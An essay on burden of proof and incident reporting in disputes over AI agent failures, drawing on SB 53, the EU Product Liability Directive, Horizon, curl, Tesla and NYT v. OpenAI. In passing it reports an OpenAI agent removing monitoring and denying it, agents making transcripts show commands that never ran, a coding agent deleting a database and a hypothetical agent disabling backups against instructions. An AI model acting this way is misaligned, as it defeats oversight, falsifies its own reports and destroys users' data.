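Under SB 53, a developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law has no equivalent of the EU's "reasonable likelihood", so it is less clear how sure a developer must be before it has "discovered" an incident. This is hardest to settle for the fourth kind of incident, which requires a judgement about deception. When an OpenAI agent removed a program's monitoring in October 2026 and then denied it, the company had a record of the false statement but no satisfying explanation for it. Whether such a case meets the definition depends on what counts as deception and how much the deception raises the risk of catastrophe.

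Most complaints users post about lost files or bad code would meet neither law's threshold. SB 53 also exempts individual reports from public records requests, and the state's annual summaries, due from 2027, will be anonymized. A reader may therefore have no way to find out whether a company reported a particular failure.

### Known, estimated or unknown

A reporter who has to write within days will not have all the facts. Sidhu and colleagues propose a form on which the reporter marks certain entries as known, estimated or unknown, and says whether the report is an initial, follow-up or final one. The form asks for a description of what the system did and puts suspected causes in a separate section. A company can then report promptly without guessing, and readers can see which figures may change.

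Keeper could have filled in much of such a form in November. It could have used its logs to mark 20 October as the known date when a helper agent first excluded ethnicity. It could have marked the share of members affected as an estimate, since its two published figures, 6.5% and one in seven, don't match. It would have had to list a model fault as a suspected cause, and the form has no field for whether Claude meant to do it.

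Sidhu and colleagues want reporters to mark every entry this way, but their form offers the three choices only for dates, numbers of people and economic damage. People often disagree more about what the system did and why, and the form covers those questions with only a text box and a list of suspected factors. A reporter who marks an entry "known" may also be wrong. Adding the basis for each entry, such as "saved change in the code" or "engineer's recollection", would help readers decide how much to rely on it.

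## Who should have to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses a disputed point when the evidence is incomplete and someone still has to decide. A judge must decide, and so must a manager choosing whether to keep using an agent. An incident database can instead list a report as alleged without resolving it.

### Two duties and a threshold

People use the phrase "burden of proof" for three different things:

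- The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence to make a question worth considering. A party that fails to do this loses the point before anyone weighs the two sides.
- The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides. It matters most at the end, because the party that carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.
- The standard of proof is how sure the decider has to be. In most English and American civil cases, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than false. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Many American states use a standard between these two for fraud, which is an accusation of intent.

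The duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade can fall on different parties. In an English assault trial, a defendant who claims self-defence only has to point to some evidence of it. The prosecution then has to persuade the jury that the defendant was not acting in self-defence.

The same division suits a complaint about an AI agent. A user who says the agent deleted a folder can meet the burden of production with a session log that contains the delete command. If the provider replies that the user approved the deletion, it should produce the record of the approval, because it has raised a new fact. The user still has to persuade people in the end. Someone online who answers a complaint with "prove it" could be asking for a log or for certainty, and the user can't tell which.

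### Whoever makes the claim must prove it

The most familiar position rests on an argument about cost:

1. Making a claim costs almost nothing, while checking one can take days.
2. Nobody can prove that a model has never done something, because that would take a complete record of every session.
3. If claims stood until someone refuted them, people could do damage by making claims faster than others could check them.
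4. So whoever makes a claim has to support it, and everyone else may set it aside until then.

Claimants often can't get the evidence they need, so a provider could defeat nearly every complaint about hidden instructions or safeguards by saying nothing. For example, no user could have proved from their own chats that Claude Fable 5 had hidden limits in June 2026.

Defenders of the rule can reply that people should claim only what they can see. This is good advice, but it lets providers leave questions of cause unanswered. The rule also applies to providers more than they tend to notice. A company that says "We never degrade our models" is making a claim about every session, and only that company has the records to support it.

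### Whoever holds the logs must produce them

A rival position starts from access to the evidence:

1. Logs can often answer a question about what a system did.
2. The party that holds the logs can look up the answer far more cheaply than anyone else could work it out.
3. That party usually also decided what to record and how long to keep it.
4. A party whose records would clear it has a reason to show them, so a refusal counts against it.
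5. So the holder has to produce the relevant records or lose the point.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a provider with clean logs may refuse too. Suppose a provider with damaging logs would refuse 90% of requests, and one with clean logs would refuse 60% to protect its customers' privacy. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If the user supplies the session ID and written permission to publish, a provider with clean logs might refuse only 10% of the time, and the ratio rises to 9. Users can therefore make a refusal much stronger evidence of damaging logs by first removing the innocent reasons for it.

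Critics of this position worry that if an accusation were enough to open the records, competitors could use accusations to learn trade secrets, and strangers could read other customers' conversations. The usual reply is that the accuser must first show that the claim is plausible, and the holder of the records then has to produce only the relevant ones. This works well for a claim about a single session, but less well for a claim about how often a system fails, which requires records from customers who never complained.

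The rule also applies to users, because they hold many of the records. Keeper, for example, has the full instructions and Slack messages behind its complaint about Claude. On this view, Kozloski has to produce them if he wants others to accept his account of the cause.

### The burden should follow the cost of error

A third position begins with what people will do if they accept the claim. Acting on a claim is a mistake if the claim is false, and ignoring it is a mistake if the claim is true. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *F* the loss from acting on it if it is false, and *M* the loss from failing to act if it is true. Acting does better on average if $pM > (1-p)F$, which is the same as

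$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read literally, that makes *F* ten times *M*, and a jury should convict only if it is at least 91% sure. An inquiry needs much less evidence than an accusation of intent, because a mistaken inquiry wastes a few days, while a mistaken accusation can ruin a reputation and is hard to take back.

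#### One report, three decisions

Suppose an employee at a small design firm says that a coding agent switched off the nightly backups after she told it to leave them alone. Her manager had thought there was a 2% chance of this. She is usually careful, and he judges that she would be ten times as likely to report it if it had happened as if it hadn't. Her report therefore raises the odds from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 17%.

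The manager then checks the session log and finds the command that disabled the backups. He thinks such an entry is 200 times as likely if the employee is right, so the probability rises to 98%. He also assumes that a provider deliberately causes one in a hundred such faults. All the figures are invented.

| Decision | Loss if the claim is false | Loss from not acting if it is true | Probability needed | After the report | After the log |
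|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend a day checking | $1,000 | $50,000 | 2% | 17% | Already done |
| Publicly blame the agent | $200,000 | $20,000 | 91% | 17% | 98% |
| Accuse the provider of intending it | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | 98% | 0.2% | 1% |

The employee's report justifies an inquiry but not blame. The manager doesn't need precise costs to decide this, because checking would be worthwhile at any price up to about $10,000. After he finds the log entry, he can reasonably blame the agent. He still has far from enough evidence to accuse the provider of intent, because the log would look the same whether or not the provider had wanted the backups off.

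The most serious objection to this method is that whoever sets the costs also determines the result. Someone who says a trillion dollars is at stake can demand an inquiry into a rumour with a one-in-a-million chance of being true. The most frightening claims would then need the least evidence, even though they are no harder to invent than others.

A defender can answer that the threshold governs what people do, not what they believe. Other people can also dispute the costs once someone has stated them. *F* should include the cost of every other claim that the same rule would let in. Investigating one rumour for $1,000 may be sensible, but investigating a thousand costs a million dollars. This answer depends on estimating how many claims will come, and people can get that badly wrong.

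#### Combining the three

The positions conflict less than they seem to, because each mainly concerns a different part of the burden. A claimant can bear the burden of persuasion and still be entitled to the other side's records after showing that the claim is plausible. The standard of proof can also rise with the seriousness of the charge.

On that basis, Kozloski's exhibits on skin-tone preferences are easily enough for people to expect Anthropic to check its own records of those sessions. His charge about the IQ model doesn't justify a similar expectation until he publishes something to check. Schirano's broader charge and Anthropic's denial are both too general to check, but only Anthropic could support its denial with figures on how Claude performs in AI research.

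### When claims are too cheap: curl

The experience of curl, a free data-transfer program that much other software uses, shows the harm a low standard of evidence can do. In April 2019, its makers began paying people who reported security flaws in it. They stopped at the end of January 2026, after a flood of AI-written reports that described no real flaw. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours that month, and 20 had arrived since the start of the year.

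curl has a small team, and each vulnerability report can take hours to rule out. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, said that fewer than one report in twenty in 2025 described a real vulnerability. If each false report takes three hours to debunk, the team spends at least 57 hours on false reports for every real flaw. In the post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, he described "a serious mental toll" and reporters who twisted whatever they found into something critical.

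According to LWN, Stenberg had tried other remedies first. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped a little.

Rejecting everything written with AI would also have been a mistake. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The team instead removed the reward. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the team said that the bounty gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems and that valid reports are still welcome.

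People who complain publicly about AI products have a similar incentive, since a dramatic post can bring its author thousands of followers and does them little harm if it turns out to be wrong. Providers and journalists can't remove that reward, but before they spend days on a complaint, they can ask for something an honest person can easily supply, such as a session ID. This is a burden of production, and its main benefit is to limit the effort wasted on mistaken inquiries.

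### When the computer gets the benefit of the doubt: Horizon

A high bar did far more harm in the prosecutions based on Horizon, the faulty accounting software that the British Post Office used in its branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters (the people who ran local branches) of theft, fraud or false accounting after Horizon showed money missing.

English law used to require anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted that rule gone. One complaint about the rule was that prosecutions could fail on technical requirements. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repeal, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts then presumed that a computer was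 working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

The burden of persuasion stayed with prosecutors, who still had to prove theft beyond reasonable doubt. The presumption shifted only the burden of production, and only on whether the computer worked, but the cases depended on that question. A subpostmaster had a terminal and some printouts. The Post Office, which was usually also the prosecutor, and Fujitsu, which had built the system, held the records of Horizon's errors. Seema Misra repeatedly asked for more of those records before her trial. She was jailed in 2010, while pregnant, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

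The presumption also concealed an error about probability. Most people would call software reliable if it falsely reported a large shortfall in only one branch in a thousand each year, but in a network of 14,000 branches it would produce 14 false shortfalls a year. If five subpostmasters a year really steal, then 14 of the 19 people under suspicion are innocent. Each court saw only one defendant, but someone who looked at the totals might have noticed the problem. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, contrasts the 900 convictions with only 90 in the eleven years before, most of which also came after Horizon's introduction in 1996.

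#### What has changed since

Parliament quashed the convictions wholesale in May 2024 but did not change the rule of evidence. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on whether to reform the presumption. The ministry worried that cases could take longer if prosecutors again had to prove that every device worked, as Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* notes.

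Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid that drawback. In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, they wanted prosecutors and their expert witnesses to carry the burden, with more scrutiny for more complicated technology. Their research project's scheme has separate tiers for complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. This seems sensible, because technicians can calibrate a breath-test machine for the one thing it does, but nobody can list everything a language model might do.

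*Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that the presumption was still in force after the public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It also mentions a bug in the courts' own software that caused evidence to be lost or to appear lost. The law does not seem to have changed by late 2026.

People can make the same presumption outside court. If a provider tells a user "our logs show that you approved this", most onlookers will assume the logs are right, and they usually are. But METR found that agents at OpenAI had made some transcripts show a command that never ran, so a user who disputes a log should at least be able to see it.

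### How the new EU rules shift the burden

The European Union has written a version of the combined rule into law. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.) It counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

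Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. A defendant who needs evidence from the claimant can ask for it too. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require a party to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would matter if a provider responded with a huge volume of raw logs.

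Article 10 covers the burden of persuasion. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court must presume some of this in certain situations. The examples in the table involve an imaginary agent that erased a family's photographs.

| What the court presumes | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | The provider won't hand over its record of the session |
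| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The provider left out a safeguard that the law requires |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The family asked the agent to sort the photographs and it erased them |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The agent has a known bug that erases folders, and a folder is gone |
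| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that what the court is to presume is likely | Nobody can trace why the model produced the command |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The provider might show, for example, that a family member erased the photographs from another device.

A defendant who won't disclose evidence is put at a disadvantage, because the product is then presumed defective. This is the directive's clearest improvement on a public argument. The presumption for difficult cases will help claimants more in some countries than in others. German civil courts normally require the judge to be convinced of a fact, so having to show only that it is likely helps a claimant there a lot. In Ireland, the ordinary civil standard is already "more likely than not".

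Claimants also don't have to prove intent or even carelessness, because the law treats a product as defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. They can therefore avoid the claim that is hardest to prove in a typical complaint about AI.

Most of the failures in recent disputes would still fall outside the directive. It compensates only natural persons, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes, so Jason Lemkin could not have claimed for the business database that Replit's agent deleted, and Keeper could not claim for its members' lost preferences. A user whose coding agent has only become worse has no claim either.

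### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case shows what can happen when a company says it doesn't have the evidence. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran off the end of a road and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver, George McGee, admitted he had been distracted.

The car had recorded the moments before the collision. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data* (2025), a hostile account that draws on the trial transcript, says that within about three minutes of the collision the car packed video and sensor data into a single file, sent it to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. When police and the plaintiffs' lawyers later asked for the data, Tesla said it could not find it.

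The lawyers then hired greentheonly, a hacker who recovers data from damaged Teslas. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) quotes the Washington Post's description of him examining a copy of the car's Autopilot memory. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the file. According to The Spokesman-Review, Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along.

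Tesla said it had handled the data clumsily and had not hidden anything on purpose. That is possible, since large companies do lose track of files. But the effect on the plaintiffs was the same either way, and they would have had to accept Tesla's word if the car's memory had not survived.

In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, as Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports. Tesla said it would appeal. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs argued mainly that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. The suggestion that Tesla had deleted data may have increased the punitive damages, but the jury gave no reasons.

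Most users of AI systems have no equivalent of the chip in that car. If a chatbot runs entirely on the provider's servers and the provider says it has no record of a session, there may be no other copy to examine.

### New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models. Its complaint included an exhibit of long passages that GPT-4 had produced almost word for word from Times articles. In a February 2024 motion to dismiss, OpenAI said that the newspaper had paid someone to hack its products. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) reproduces the main passage of the motion. OpenAI said that getting these results took "tens of thousands of attempts" and deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use, and that the prompts included parts of the articles.

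The Times replied in March that it had needed only the first few words or sentences of an article as a prompt, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). Both accounts could be accurate, since a short prompt may work only after many tries. Either way, passages that long are good evidence that GPT-4 had memorised the articles. But if ordinary users almost never get such passages, it is harder to argue that people read them in place of the newspaper.

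In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets' OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reports that he relied partly on the hundreds of pages of examples. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they deserve a hearing, so hand-picked examples can be enough.

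#### The 20 million conversations

The Times and other news outlets needed OpenAI's logs to find out what ordinary users had received. OpenAI (2025) described the negotiations in an objection it filed on 24 November 2025. In May 2024 the outlets asked for logs related to their articles. OpenAI said it stored old conversations in compressed form and couldn't search them without unpacking billions, so the two sides agreed to use a sample. The outlets proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

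The outlets chose the conversations from a list that showed little besides information such as dates. This was a good way to draw the sample, because neither side could pick conversations by their content. The sides then disagreed about who would read them. OpenAI offered to run searches and hand over the matches. The outlets wanted all 20 million, with identifying details removed, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them on 10 November.

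OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that millions of uninvolved people had a right to privacy. The outlets themselves estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were relevant, which is a strong argument against reading the rest. But anyone who relied on OpenAI's searches would have to trust the defendant to choose terms that caught paraphrases as well as exact copies. The outlets also said they needed the logs to rebut the hacking charge, according to Reuters' *OpenAI loses fight to keep ChatGPT logs secret in copyright case* (2025).

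Wang had cited a case in which Anthropic gave music publishers an entire sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered to do so. On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld Wang's orders and rejected both the search proposal and the privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from after the filter was installed would make copying look rarer than it had been.

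The logs have not settled the dispute. In July the outlets asked the court to penalise OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. They said an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's claims about its ability to search its data. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson calling these allegations "blatantly false". *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the penalties could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, and that OpenAI denies breaking any order to preserve data. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. It had also not decided the main copyright questions by 2 November, when *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) described the publishers as still waiting.

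### What a public dispute lacks

The Times could test OpenAI's answer because a court could compel disclosure. In September 2026 the outlets published internal remarks that no outside critic could have obtained. CNA's *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* reports that the outlets quoted OpenAI's head of ChatGPT as calling the company's products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. The outlets chose the quotations, but the companies can show the judge the rest of the documents. When Anthropic denied in November that it had trained Claude to sabotage work, nobody could compel it to release its training records or internal messages. Outside access such as METR's depends on the company's consent.

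Witnesses in court also testify under oath, as Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, did when he agreed that chatbots had substituted for going to the underlying source. A witness who knowingly lies about something important commits a crime. A company that misleads the public on X may break consumer or securities law, but a vague denial carries little risk, and a user who exaggerates a complaint risks even less.

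Lawyers can cross-examine a witness until the answers are specific. In court, an engineer who says "we can't search the logs" has to explain whether that means impossible, slow or expensive. On social media, people can stop replying when a question is awkward. Kozloski answered some of his critics and Edwin Arbus of Anthropic answered some of his company's, but each could choose which questions to take.

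Courts also set a deadline for evidence, after which someone has to decide the case. The burden of persuasion has an effect only then. Public disputes have no such deadline, so neither side ever has to lose. Astropulse, the pixel artist, was still collecting material for Anthropic at the end of November, and nothing happens if he never sends it.

These tools are slow and expensive, so hardly anyone will sue over a lost folder. The Times first requested logs about twenty months before Stein's order, and the verdict against Tesla came more than six years after the crash. Courts may also keep the evidence from the public, as with the sealed transcripts in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

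People in a public dispute can copy some of this voluntarily. The user can give the provider written permission to publish everything about one session. The provider can name an engineer who will answer follow-up questions. Both can agree on a deadline for publishing their evidence, and on what readers should conclude if either side publishes nothing.
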